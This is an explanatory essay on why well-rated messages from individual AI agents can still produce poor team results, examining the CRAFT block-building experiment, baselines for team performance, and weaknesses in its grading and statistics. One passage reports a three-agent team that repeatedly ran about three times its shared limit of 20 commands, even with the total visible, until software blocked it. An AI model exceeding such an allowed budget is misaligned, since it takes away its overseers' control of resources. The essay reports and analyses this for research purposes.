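# Why Better Messages from Individual AI Agents Need Not Make a Better Team

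## How can every message be good and the team's result still be bad?

A language-model team is a group of AI agents that work on one task and exchange messages about it. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes actions and writes messages over several turns. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes a team of 16 Claude agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). People build teams mainly because a single agent can take in only so much text and do only so much at once. But a team can fail at its task even when every member reasons soundly and every message is clear and true.

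*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language models to networks of computers. In both, each member works from its own local information and learns about the others' work through messages. Several members work at the same time, and any of them can make a mistake. A language model's local information is its context, the text it has available when it produces its next output, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages. If an agent has a fact in its context but leaves it out of its messages, the rest of the team has to work without that fact.

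Agents can exchange messages in different ways. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes in its documentation between subagents, which mostly report back to a main agent, and teammates, which write to each other directly and share a task list. Experiments use simpler arrangements. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four agents first answer a question privately and then state their answers to the group. They discuss the question for four rounds, speaking in random order with the whole transcript in view, and a majority vote on their final answers decides the result. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a building task. Three agents called Directors each see one side of a target structure made of blocks and write instructions. A fourth agent, the Builder, moves the blocks based on those instructions and never sees the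 target. A majority vote can still produce the right answer when one agent is confused, but in the building task every instruction has to go through the Builder.

### Three separate measurements

Solo performance is how well one agent does the task alone, with all the information it needs. Individual message quality is a score for one agent's message by itself, based on criteria such as accuracy, novelty and clarity. The collective outcome is how well the team's final product or decision meets the task's standard. Experimenters have had to design their tests with some care to find out whether solo performance and message quality predict the collective outcome.

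In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) compared how well models solved small mazes alone and in pairs. They first gave a model the complete maze, then the same kind of maze as two copies with different cells blanked out. Finally, they gave one blanked copy each to two instances of the model, which had to agree on every move. The second condition tested whether a model could combine the partial maps by itself. If it couldn't, its failure in a pair would reveal little about conversation. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone, so solo scores didn't measure everything the pairs needed.

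Nath and colleagues similarly distinguish between a message and its effect. One AI grader scores each Director's message on criteria such as whether it adds anything new and whether it uses what only that Director can see. Another grader reads all the messages of a turn together and judges whether they contain enough for a sensible Builder to find at least one correct move. This property, called joint sufficiency, can't be judged from any single message. In CRAFT, the group of models with the better-rated messages built the worse structures. This is a ranking reversal, in which the models that score higher individually form the teams that score lower.

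Simple arithmetic can produce such a reversal. Suppose a listener needs three facts, A, B and C, and cannot guess any of them. A message is 95% reliable if it has a 95% chance of getting its fact across correctly, and each message succeeds or fails independently of the others.

Team 1 sends three messages, each 95% reliable, all about fact A. The listener will almost certainly learn A, since all three messages fail together only once in 8,000 tries, but it will never learn B or C, so its chance of having all three facts it needs is zero. Team 2 sends one message about each fact, each only 70% reliable, so its listener gets all three facts with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Averaging the message scores would still rank Team 1 first, by 95 to 70.

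Making Team 1's messages perfect would not change its chance of success. Raising Team 2's reliability from 70% to 80% would lift its chance of success from 0.343 to 0.512. If Team 1 kept its 95% reliability but divided the facts among its members, its chance would be 0.857. Better messages therefore help once the messages together cover what the listener needs.

The example depends on two choices. First, the task requires all three facts. If any one were enough, Team 1 would succeed almost always and Team 2 with probability 0.973, so the message scores would rank the teams correctly. Second, the score counts only reliability. If it also counted novelty, Team 1's repetitions would score lower, but a team would still score well if its members reported three new and true things and left out the deciding fact.

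Like messages, actions can each be reasonable and still produce a bad result together. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team of three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for the runs it used, but the team used about three times the limit. It exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four of five when the agents could see the running total. This stopped when the surrounding software refused any command after the twentieth. Five trials are few, but the problem is clear enough: the limit applied to the team's total, and no agent was responsible for that total.

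### What a team's score should be compared with

Whether a result is bad depends on what one expected. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, imagine people who can each pull 100 kg alone but pull only 105 kg together in groups of four. Each group pulls more than any one member could, but the result is poor compared with the 400 kg that its members could pull in total if each pulled separately.

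Four yardsticks are useful for judging language-model teams, and a team can meet some and miss others. In an invented example, three agents diagnose 100 machine faults, and each sees a third of the records. Working alone, they get 50, 40 and 30 diagnoses right, and at least one of them is right on 70 of the faults. A single agent with all the records gets 85 right. After discussing the cases, the team gets 55 right.

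| Yardstick | What it is | Score to match | The team, at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | Mean score of the members working alone | 40 | passes |
| Best-member baseline | Score of the strongest single member working alone | 50 | passes |
| At-least-one-correct bound | Score if the team always adopted a correct answer that any member had | 70 | fails |
| One agent given all the information | Score of a single agent that sees every record | 85 | fails |

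The average member is the easiest baseline to beat. A team can beat it and still be a waste of money, because its owner might do better to keep only the strongest agent, which is why the best-member baseline is also needed. The at-least-one-correct bound shows how often some member had the right answer, including the cases where the team then lost it. This bound is a ceiling for teams that choose among their members' answers, but a discussion that combined two partial answers into a complete one could in principle exceed it. The last yardstick, a single agent with all the records, measures how much the team loses by having the information split up. Only that agent's score, 85, is solo performance in the sense defined above, since each member working alone lacked two thirds of the records. Using such an agent is not always practical because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, privacy and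 organisational rules may leave agents with different information.

Real teams show the same split. Pappu and colleagues had a team of four models answer GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Working alone, the members averaged 67.3% and the best scored 78%. Together they scored 76%, slightly below the best member. When told which member was the expert on each question, the team scored 83%, which is above the best member but below the 88.8% of questions that at least one member answered correctly.

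The size of the shortfall also depends on the baseline. Pappu and colleagues emphasise shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% across five benchmarks, relative to the at-least-one-correct bound. Teams without the hint about the expert trailed the best single model by two percentage points or less on four of the benchmarks, and by 10.5 points on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems. With 100 questions per benchmark, a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

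The at-least-one-correct bound also rises as a team grows, whether or not the team can use the extra answers. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 small open-weight models on grade-school mathematics, with the agents answering before giving any explanation. A single agent was right 34.3% of the time. Among thirty agents running the same model, at least one was right on 54.4% of the problems. A vote among five agents did no better than one agent and was right 34.1% of the time.

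When the members hold private information, facts that only one of them can see, the first three yardsticks can all be too lenient. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, wrote 65 decision tasks in which the facts that everyone sees favour a wrong option and the facts that correct the error are divided among the agents. Before any discussion, the agents were right in only 8% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, as the design intends. A team could therefore beat its best member and still have pooled very little information. Comparing the team with a fully informed agent exposes the problem. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while teams with the facts divided among them did so only 30.1% of the time.

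### An older account of the same problem

Psychologists met this difficulty in human groups decades ago. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, Steiner (1966) complained that researchers often failed to distinguish what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. He proposed that actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses. Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they combined their resources in the best way for the task. In a tug-of-war, it is the sum of everyone's strength. Where the group needs one right answer, it is the level of the best member, and where everyone must succeed, as on a climbing rope, it is the level of the weakest. Process losses are the shortfall from this potential. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck recount a 1954 study of American air crews, each with a pilot,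 a navigator and a gunner. When the pilot had the solution to a problem before the discussion, the crew failed to adopt it one time in ten. When the low-ranking gunner had it, they failed to adopt it one time in three. Later psychologists added a term for process gains, since working together can also make members better. Because the equation defines process losses only as the gap between potential and actual productivity, explaining a team's failure also requires finding where the loss occurred.

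### Where the loss can arise

When a team of language-model agents does badly, the cause may lie in what the members send, how the messages combine, how the listener receives them, or how alike the members are. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) reports experiments that separate the first three.

A team can lose information simply because a member leaves it out of a message. In one of these experiments, one agent had an error code and its partner had the manual for looking it up. With Gemma, one of the models used, the first agent left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

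Messages can also be accurate individually but useless when combined. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Asked for the probability that the two match, each agent correctly answers 50%, whichever type it has seen, so combining their answers doesn't show whether the customer got the right connector. The agents could have settled this by naming the types. In a fuller version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

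A model can receive all the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, together with the position to look up, and it read off the correct entry in 22 of 25 cases. When they allowed the same model to reason for longer about the same message, it was correct in all 25.

Similarity among agents hurts a team before they exchange any messages. If thirty agents that are each right 34.3% of the time made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right on practically every problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that at least one was right on only 54.4% of problems, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. On those problems, the team often has no correct answer for a good message to pass on.

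## What happened when teams with better messages built worse structures?

CRAFT, the building task in which the ranking of models reversed, began as a puzzle for people. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) gave three people a tablet each, showing one side of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and had them tell a fourth person, who had no picture, how to build it. Nine of the ten groups succeeded, taking about seven minutes and 33 block moves on average. The tenth worked for 54 minutes and failed. People doing this puzzle question and correct each other constantly. In one exchange that Nath and colleagues reproduce, a group took half a minute and 23 short remarks, many of them questions from the builder, to settle the removal of one small red block.

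### The game

Nath and colleagues turned the puzzle into a text game for language models. The board is a three-by-three grid, and each position can hold a stack of up to three blocks. Blocks come in five colours and two sizes. A small block fills one cell, and a large block fills two neighbouring cells. The reported target size of 21 to 25 blocks seems to count each large block twice, because seven of the nine positions always hold full stacks of three, which already account for 21. A game lasts 20 turns of one move each, which leaves little time for mistakes. Only 16 of the 300 games ended early with a complete structure.

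One Director sees the left wall of the target, another the far wall and another the right wall. The far wall shares a corner stack with each side wall, so the far-wall Director sees only one stack that no other Director can describe. The views can seem to conflict. When a large block lies along the far wall and ends in the left corner, the left-wall Director sees only its end, and the left-wall view lists the block as small. In one example, the left-wall Director asks for a small orange block, and the far-wall Director, who sees both halves, corrects the size before the Builder acts.

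On each turn the software picks one to three Directors at random to speak. Each first reasons in private, comparing its wall with the current board to find missing or misplaced blocks. Then it writes a public message, which should be a short, clear instruction. The Builder and the other Directors see only the message, so a Director can work out the right move and still leave out a crucial detail when it condenses its reasoning into a sentence.

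The Builder in every game is GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It can place a block, remove one or ask for clarification. To keep the Builder's own spatial reasoning from deciding the results, the software shows it up to five moves already verified on a copy of the board. Some of these moves add the next missing block to a stack. Others remove a wrong or surplus block, or a correct block that has a wrong one underneath. The Builder is instructed to choose the move that at least one Director seems to be asking for, and to ask for clarification if none fits.

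The Builder often tried moves that were not on the list. It asked at most one question per Director model in nearly 400 turns, so these games lack the back-and-forth that took up so much of the human conversation.

The software measures progress as the average of three scores. Suppose a stack should hold blue, green and red blocks, from bottom to top, and the Builder has put red directly on blue. The first score ignores order and gives 2/3, because two of the three blocks are there. The second counts only blocks in the right layer, here just the blue one, and gives 1/3. The third gives credit only when a stack contains exactly the right set of blocks, so it gives 0. The average is 1/3. Repairing this stack takes three turns, because the Builder has to take off the red block, add the green one and put the red one back.

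Fifteen models served as Directors, each filling all three Director roles and playing the same 20 targets. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their names include their size in billions of parameters, as in Mistral-7B. The other seven were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nath and colleagues call these seven "frontier" models, although several are small or, by late 2026, old.

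### What the graders looked for

Progress measures how well a team built. To assess how well its members reasoned and communicated, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the turns with three sets of yes-or-no questions. A yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and an unclear answer as 0.5, and the score is the average.

The spatial grounding questions concern a Director's private reasoning. They cover whether the Director has found a block that is really missing from its wall, whether it has the right layer given what is already in the stack, and whether its intended move is physically possible.

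CRAFT measures the quality of individual messages with its mind modelling questions, which concern the public message. The grader judges whether the message is new, whether it uses what only the sender can see, whether the Builder could carry it out without asking anything further, and whether it deals with any conflicting instruction from another Director. The grader doesn't see the verified moves when answering, so a message can score well for being new, specific and clear even if it asks for the wrong move.

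CRAFT measures joint sufficiency with its pragmatic sufficiency questions. The grader judges whether the turn's messages together give the correct block colour and size for at least one verified move, and whether they identify a single position on the board or could refer to several. For these questions, the grader does see the verified moves, along with the Builder's statement of what it was doing.

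### Better scores, worse structures

The proprietary group averaged 0.829 for spatial grounding, against 0.658 for the open-weight group, and 0.642 for mind modelling, against 0.502. But its structures were worse, with average progress of 0.387 against 0.525. Apart from progress, the open-weight group scored higher only on joint sufficiency, with 0.499 against 0.452.

The averages hide large differences within each group, as a selection of seven models shows. The last column gives the number of turns, out of 20, on which the Builder tried to remove a block.

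| Director model | Group | Spatial grounding | Mind modelling | Joint sufficiency | Progress | Removal turns out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Proprietary | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.354 | 0.675 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.494 | 0.588 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Proprietary | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 | 0.312 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 | 0.285 | 7.9 |
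| Mistral-7B | Open-weight | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.510 | 0.631 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-7B | Open-weight | 0.753 | 0.530 | 0.513 | 0.612 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-32B | Open-weight | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.476 | 0.339 | 9.0 |

Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest message score of all 15 models and the highest progress score. GPT-4.1-Mini had the highest scores for both reasoning and messages, but its teams made about half as much progress as GPT-4o's. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o made about as much progress as the best open-weight models, while the other five proprietary models finished below the weakest open-weight model, Qwen-32B. The standard errors on the progress scores are mostly around 0.05, so the order of Gemini-3-Flash, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4.1-Mini is too far behind all three for chance to explain the gap.

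The three open-weight models in the table have almost the same message scores, between 0.530 and 0.571, but Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B made nearly twice as much progress as Qwen-32B, a difference that message quality can't explain.

Across all 15 models, the correlation between the overall message score and progress was −0.603, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was −0.619 for the question about adding new information but only −0.273 for spatial grounding, which is weak enough to be chance with so few models. Message length made no difference.

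GPT-4.1-Mini could clearly build these structures when it didn't have to work from other agents' instructions, so the low scores don't mean that the models were incapable of the task. A follow-up, *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), let a single Builder see all three walls and gave it three correct moves to choose from at each step. The Builder ended with 92% to 93% of the structure complete, whether it ran on GPT-4.1-Mini or a newer model. The follow-up then added Directors and let every agent see all three walls, so nobody had private information. These teams ended with only 40% to 46% complete. Some games started from a partly built structure, and if that part is excluded, the lone Builder added more than 60 percentage points and the teams 10 to 16. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the team's Builder had a tool for trying out moves instead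 of a list of correct ones.

### How removals use up a game

The weak teams in CRAFT spent much of their time taking blocks off the board. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the Directors, the Builder tried to remove a block on 54.0% of turns, compared with 12.4% with Mistral-7B. According to the software, the board needed a removal on just over 5% of turns in the Gemini games and nearly 25% in the Mistral games.

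A team that spends 11 turns on removals has nine left for placing blocks. Even if all nine put a large block in the right place, they would fill only 18 cells, and the smallest target has 21. Successful removals would lower the total further.

Nath and colleagues call the difference between attempted and necessary removals the remove gap. It was +0.467 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which means about nine unnecessary removal turns per game, and −0.124 for Mistral-7B, which removed less than it should have. Across the 15 models, the gap correlated with progress at −0.780, more strongly than any message score did.

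They also propose an explanation they call a correction spiral. A Director compares the board with its wall and notices a block that doesn't belong there. Perhaps no other Director can see this, so it tells the Builder to take the block away. By the grader's standards this is a good message because it is new, specific, and based on the Director's private information. But the Builder has only one move per turn, and two other Directors may be pointing to other blocks that don't fit their walls.

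Repairs can also take many turns because the blocks are in stacks. If a wrong block lies beneath two correct ones, the Builder needs three removals and three placements to fix it. Those six turns, almost a third of the game, correct one cell. Six placements elsewhere on the board could have filled between six and twelve cells. A Director who reports the wrong block is telling the truth, and may be pointing to a real error, but doesn't tell the Builder whether the repair is worth the turns.

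In some games, Directors running on GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite asked for too many removals within the first three turns, when the board was almost empty and there was little to correct. Nath and colleagues conclude that these models were prone to over-removal and were not just reacting to mistakes.

Teams also did poorly when the Builder removed too little. In the games with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a removal was needed on almost nine turns out of 20, but the Builder attempted one on only three. Those teams reached a progress score of 0.419, well below Mistral-7B's, so uncorrected errors seem to have held them back.

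Many attempted moves in the weaker teams failed, most often because the layer was wrong. Layer errors caused failures on 7.0% of the turns on which a verified move was available with Qwen-7B as Directors, 25.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36.5% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In one of the Claude games, a Director asked for a small green block on the "second level" of a stack that already held two blocks. The block belonged on the top layer, which is layer 2 because the game numbers its layers from zero. The Builder counted from one and tried to place it on the middle layer, which was already occupied.

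The seven models with the highest removal rates also have the most layer errors. The software lets the Builder remove only the top block of a stack, so a removal that names the wrong layer fails and the block stays where it is. On the next turn, the Director may see the same block and ask for its removal again. Some of the high removal rates probably come from these repeated attempts rather than from Directors finding more to correct.

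### Five turns of one game

A game with Qwen-32B as Directors shows how this happens. By turn 10, the left wall had a small yellow block and a large blue one in the bottom layer. A large orange block lay in the middle layer, across the far corner and the position next to it. Nothing was on top of the orange block, so the Builder could have removed it. Instead, the software's first suggestion on each of the next five turns was to place a small green block on the stack in the far left corner.

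On turn 10, the left-wall Director told the Builder to remove the large orange block from its bottom layer. The far-wall Director, who could see the same corner, also asked the Builder to remove an orange block at the bottom. Both Directors named the wrong layer. The Builder tried to remove a block from the bottom layer, and the software rejected the move because another block was on top of it.

On turn 11, the far-wall Director repeated its request, but the Builder followed the right-wall Director, who was talking about a small orange block on the other side of the board. The Builder removed a small orange block from the far end of the right wall. On turn 12, the left-wall Director again asked for the large orange block to be removed. The Builder again followed the right-wall Director and placed a small orange block at the near end of the right wall. Progress rose from 0.355 after turn 11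 to 0.386 after turn 12.

On turn 13, the left-wall and far-wall Directors both repeated the original mistake. The Builder tried the impossible removal again and failed again. On turn 14, the left-wall Director repeated the instruction. The right-wall Director, who couldn't see the block, now supported the request and repeated the wrong layer. The Builder tried the removal and failed a third time.

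The Builder and the game's setup were also at fault. The Builder's instructions tell it to prioritize anything two or more Directors agree on, so a shared mistake outranked a list of correct moves. They also tell it to work out the layer from the board and never to trust the layer a Director gives. If GPT-4o-mini had done this, it would have tried to take the orange block from the middle layer. Nath and colleagues also point out that nothing in the game recorded the failed removal or the reason for it, so the Directors went on repeating their request.

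This game is good evidence that failed corrections can waste turns. It is weaker evidence that the trouble starts when Directors attend to what only they can see, because the orange block extended into the corner that two Directors shared, and they failed by making the same error about the block.

### Does private information lead to removals?

The evidence for that part of the explanation is statistical. One of the mind modelling questions is whether a message focuses on information that only its sender can see. Models that scored higher on this question tended to make less progress. Nath and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether excess removals explained the connection. This method checks whether one variable is related to another through a third.

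They compared how well different measurements predicted the 15 models' progress. The usual score for this is R², the share of the differences in progress that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an R² of 1 means it is perfect.

In predicting progress, the score for using one's unique perspective had an R² of 0.330 by itself, the remove gap had 0.609, and the two together had 0.633. The perspective score therefore added only 0.024 to the remove gap's R². I would expect it to add more if attention to private information had also harmed the teams in some separate way, such as by making the messages harder to follow. After controlling for the remove gap, the correlation between the perspective score and progress was −0.247. With 15 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third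 of the time.

Nath and colleagues take this as proof of a causal chain, in which careful use of a private view leads to requests for corrections, and the corrections use up the turns. The numbers fit that chain, but they would also fit a common cause, for instance if some models both write more distinctive messages and misjudge layers more often. Nobody varied how closely the same model attended to its own wall to see whether the number of removals changed. Fifteen models are also too few to rule out a moderate separate effect, so their term "full mediation" is too strong. The second half of the explanation, which links excess removals to poor progress, is better supported, since it is easy to see how a wasted turn leaves a structure unfinished.

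### What separates a good turn from a bad one

Comparing whole models does not show what goes wrong on a particular turn, so Nath and colleagues divided the turns by whether the Builder made a verified move. The more often a model's Directors got the Builder to make verified moves, the more progress that model tended to make, with a correlation of 0.962. This is close to true by definition, since a verified move is one that brings the structure nearer to the target.

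Average scores for spatial grounding and mind modelling were nearly the same whether or not the Builder made a verified move, so the Directors' reasoning and messages were about as good on both kinds of turn. But the joint sufficiency scores were much lower on turns without a verified move. The score for whether the messages specified the correct colour and size of a needed block was between 0.69 and 0.73 on turns with a verified move, and between 0.11 and 0.18 on the others.

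The Qwen-32B game suggests how a team's messages can score well on a bad turn. "Remove the large orange block" names an action and a block, so the Builder can act on it without asking anything. A grader who doesn't know which moves are correct has little reason to mark it down. But if no verified move involves that block, the message doesn't help the Builder find one. More messages of the same kind don't help either, and they can make things worse when two Directors agree.

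The contrast comes partly from how the graders work. The joint sufficiency grader compares the messages directly with the verified moves and reads the Builder's account of its own move, so its scores unsurprisingly follow the Builder's success. Access to the verified moves can't be the whole reason, because the grader also had them when it scored spatial grounding, and those scores still failed to distinguish good turns from bad ones.

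Joint sufficiency is also much less useful for predicting which models will do well overall. In the published averages for the 15 models, its correlation with progress is only about 0.08. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the highest joint sufficiency, 0.620, but finished in the lower half of the table. Gemini-3-Flash scored just 0.354 but built the best structures, perhaps because a Builder given a list of correct moves can do well with very little guidance.

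## How far can the reversed ranking be trusted?

The most serious doubt about CRAFT concerns the list of verified moves that the software shows the Builder. Each entry names the block, its position and its layer, and both cells for a large block, so the Builder can make the move without any information from the Directors. A Builder that ignored the Directors and took the first move on the list every turn would have beaten every team in the experiment.

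This follows from the rules. On an empty board, every verified move places a correct block. A Builder that makes only such moves never has anything to remove, and it always has a move available because it can add a block missing from the lowest unfinished layer. After 20 turns it would have filled at least 20 cells, and more if some blocks were large. The largest target has 25 cells, so the structure would be at least 80% complete. Gemini-3-Flash's teams averaged 72% on the same measure (the share of cells with the right block in the right layer), and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's averaged 27%.

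Nath and colleagues argue that the list doesn't make the game easy, since the Builder still has to work out which move the Directors mean. That is true if the Builder follows its instructions. But it also means that progress depends heavily on how often the Directors' messages lead the Builder away from the list. The Builder can pick a verified move when a vague message fits several on the list, but when a message clearly asks for the wrong block, the Builder may carry it out even though it fits none of them. If this happens often, teams with clear messages will lose to teams with vague ones for a reason specific to this game.

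The obvious control is to give the Builder the list and no Directors, but Nath and colleagues report no such games. The lone Builder in the follow-up by VanderHoeven and colleagues comes close, but it could also see the target. GPT-4o-mini might use the list badly on its own, so someone would have to run the control to find out.

Two of the Builder's instructions make the problem worse. The first is the rule about agreement between Directors, which kept the Builder repeating a mistake in the Qwen-32B game. The second requires the Builder to follow the most specific instruction when all three Directors disagree. Being specific also helps a message score well, so the rules favor well-rated mistakes over vaguer messages. Models that scored higher on specificity tended to make less progress, with a correlation of −0.514, though the result is borderline (p = 0.05).

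Some messages from Gemini-3-Flash, the model with the lowest message scores and the best structures, were cut off. In a side analysis, Nath and colleagues counted which Directors the Builder credited for its verified moves, and discarded credits for messages that were empty, cut off or copied. They discarded 21% of the credits for Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 9% to 16% for the other proprietary models. On one turn, one Director was silent and another's message was cut off, but the Builder still put a large blue block in the right position and failed only to name its second cell. When a verified move was available, this Builder made one 82% of the time, the highest rate for any model. Perhaps the short messages contained just enough information, but these results would also fit if the Builder does best when the Directors interfere least.

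A shortage of verified moves can't explain the weak teams. Such moves were available on roughly 85% of turns or more, whichever model directed.

### Two groups with different settings

Nath and colleagues ran the open-weight models at temperature 0 and the proprietary models at 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. They also limited the open-weight models to 512 tokens (word fragments) per response, while the GPT models could use 2,000 and the Claude and Gemini models 3,000.

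The larger allowance should have helped the proprietary teams, so it can't easily explain why they built less. It may have raised their reasoning scores, though, because 512 tokens leave little room to compare a wall with the board block by block. The difference in temperature could have helped or hurt them. Since both settings differ between the two groups but not within them, the group averages can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the settings.

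Nath and colleagues do answer two related doubts. The open-weight models weren't working with less information, because every Director received the same kinds of input (its view of the target, the current board and the conversation so far). Message length was practically unrelated to progress (r = 0.046), so overlong messages to the Builder don't explain why the proprietary models did worse.

The Directors also had personalities. A "skeptical" Director was to question assumptions, and an "observant" one was to flag inconsistencies. Every model received the same assignments, so they can't have favoured one group directly. But a model that follows instructions more faithfully may play these fault-finding roles more thoroughly, and so ask for more removals. Comparing removal rates across the personalities would show whether this happened.

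The experiment is also a poor test of whether stronger models make worse teams, because five of the seven proprietary models are smaller, cheaper versions with "Mini", "Flash" or "Lite" in their names. The difference between the groups is itself uncertain if each model counts as one observation. A standard test on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.09 for progress and 0.11 for message quality, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

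### How reliable are the message scores?

GPT-4o-mini graded the turns, and it was also the Builder and one of the 15 Director models. No people graded any turns, because Nath and colleagues thought there were too many. Instead, they had GPT-4o regrade a sample and compared the two models' answers.

The agreement was modest. Weighted kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.28 for spatial grounding, 0.40 for mind modelling and 0.50 for joint sufficiency. On whether a Director had identified the correct layer, the two models gave the same answer only 47% of the time. That disagreement is worrying because layer errors were the most common reason for failed moves.

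Nath and colleagues reply that GPT-4o was simply stricter, and that the two graders ranked the models similarly on the questions that matter most. The rank correlation was good (0.75) for the use of a Director's unique view, but it was 0.53 averaged over all the mind modelling questions and only 0.23 for whether a message faithfully conveyed the Director's reasoning. Both graders are OpenAI models from the same family, so they may share some errors.

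The small standard errors on the scores do little to show that the reversed ranking can be trusted. They come partly from having the same model grade the same turns three times, which tests the grader's consistency but not its accuracy. The games themselves weren't repeated in this way, since the 300 games reported are exactly one for each combination of 15 models and 20 targets.

A result that seems to favour joint sufficiency has a similar weakness. One of the joint sufficiency questions is whether a sensible Builder could find a verified move from the messages alone. Unlike the overall joint sufficiency score, the answers to this question predict progress fairly well across the 15 models, with a correlation of 0.666. But here too, the grader had read the Builder's account of its move, so the answers may partly reflect the Builder's success.

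The definition of quality matters even more than the grading. The mind modelling score doesn't measure whether the requested move is correct, although most people would count accuracy as part of a good message. A finding that clear mistakes do more damage than vague ones would be much less surprising than a finding that good messages do damage.

### What can 15 models show?

The correlation of −0.603 between message quality and progress has only one data point per model, so one unusual model can change it considerably. The published averages are enough to check this.

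| Models included | Correlation between message quality and progress |
|---|---|
| All 15 | −0.60 |
| All except Gemini-3-Flash | −0.50 |
| All except Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −0.65 |
| The 7 proprietary models | −0.69 |
| The 6 proprietary models other than Gemini-3-Flash | −0.01 |
| The 8 open-weight models | +0.22 |
| The 7 open-weight models other than DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −0.49 |

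The overall relationship stays negative, although without Gemini-3-Flash it is no longer significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). Among the proprietary models, the relationship depends entirely on Gemini-3-Flash, the model with the cut-off messages, and among the open-weight models, leaving out DeepSeek-V2-Lite reverses the sign. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects the difference between the two groups, which ran with different settings.

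Nath and colleagues also tested many measurements against the same 15 progress scores. With 21 grading questions, about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if none were related to progress. The link between excess removals and progress is strong enough to hold up after allowing for the number of tests, but the link between message quality and progress (p = 0.017) is not.

The removal figures are also inconsistent. Llama-8B's remove gap is +0.080 in one place and −0.057 in another, and for several models the gap does not match the difference between the published rates. Recalculating the gaps from those rates weakens the correlation between excess removals and progress from −0.78 to −0.69, which is still strong.

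There is a stranger problem in the analysis of the proprietary models alone. Nath and colleagues report a correlation of −0.970 between excess removals and progress, with p = 0.006. The usual test converts a correlation r from n models into

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and then looks up how often chance would produce a t that far from zero. For seven models, t is −8.92 and p is about 0.0003. For five models, t is −6.91 and p is 0.006, as reported. A second p-value in the same analysis, 0.876 for a correlation of 0.098, also fits five models and not seven. Nath and colleagues probably computed these figures on only five of the seven models they describe. The mistake doesn't overturn the result, since the published averages for all seven give a correlation of −0.93 and a p-value of 0.002.

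The open-weight models are a bigger problem for the proposed explanation. Among them, those that paid more attention to private information tended to make slightly more progress, with a correlation of +0.312. Nath and colleagues suggest that only models that are good enough at using their private view fall into correction spirals. This is possible, but with eight models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

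### Why a correlation can't show that anyone listened

Even with hundreds of models, comparing scores with progress would not show whether a message changed what the Builder did. Researchers had already met this problem in studying agents that invent their own signals. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages affect what the receiver does.

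The researchers trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game in which each player's reward depended on both players' choices. The rewards changed at random every round, and both players could see them. Before choosing, each player sent the other a symbol. The symbols came to predict the sender's next action, which looks like communication. But changing a symbol while keeping everything else the same had practically no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

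They then trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived. The original symbols still predicted the sender's actions about as well as before. This happened because one network produced both the symbol and the action. When separate networks produced them, the connection almost disappeared.

The receivers had little reason to attend to the symbols, because they could already get most of the same information from the rewards they saw. CRAFT's Builder is in a similar position, since it is given a list of correct moves. The repeated failed removals show that it reacts to some messages, but the grader scores don't show how often it does so, or whether a better message makes its next move better or worse.

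Nath and colleagues' count of credited Directors doesn't settle this either. The Builder credited the three Directors about equally (33%, 35% and 32%), but it might choose a move from the list and then name whichever Director's message happens to fit. Nath and colleagues note that these shares are not causal.

Success at a task also doesn't prove that agents listen to each other. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes agents with large neural networks that memorized their environment and solved the task without using their language.

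### Changing the messages

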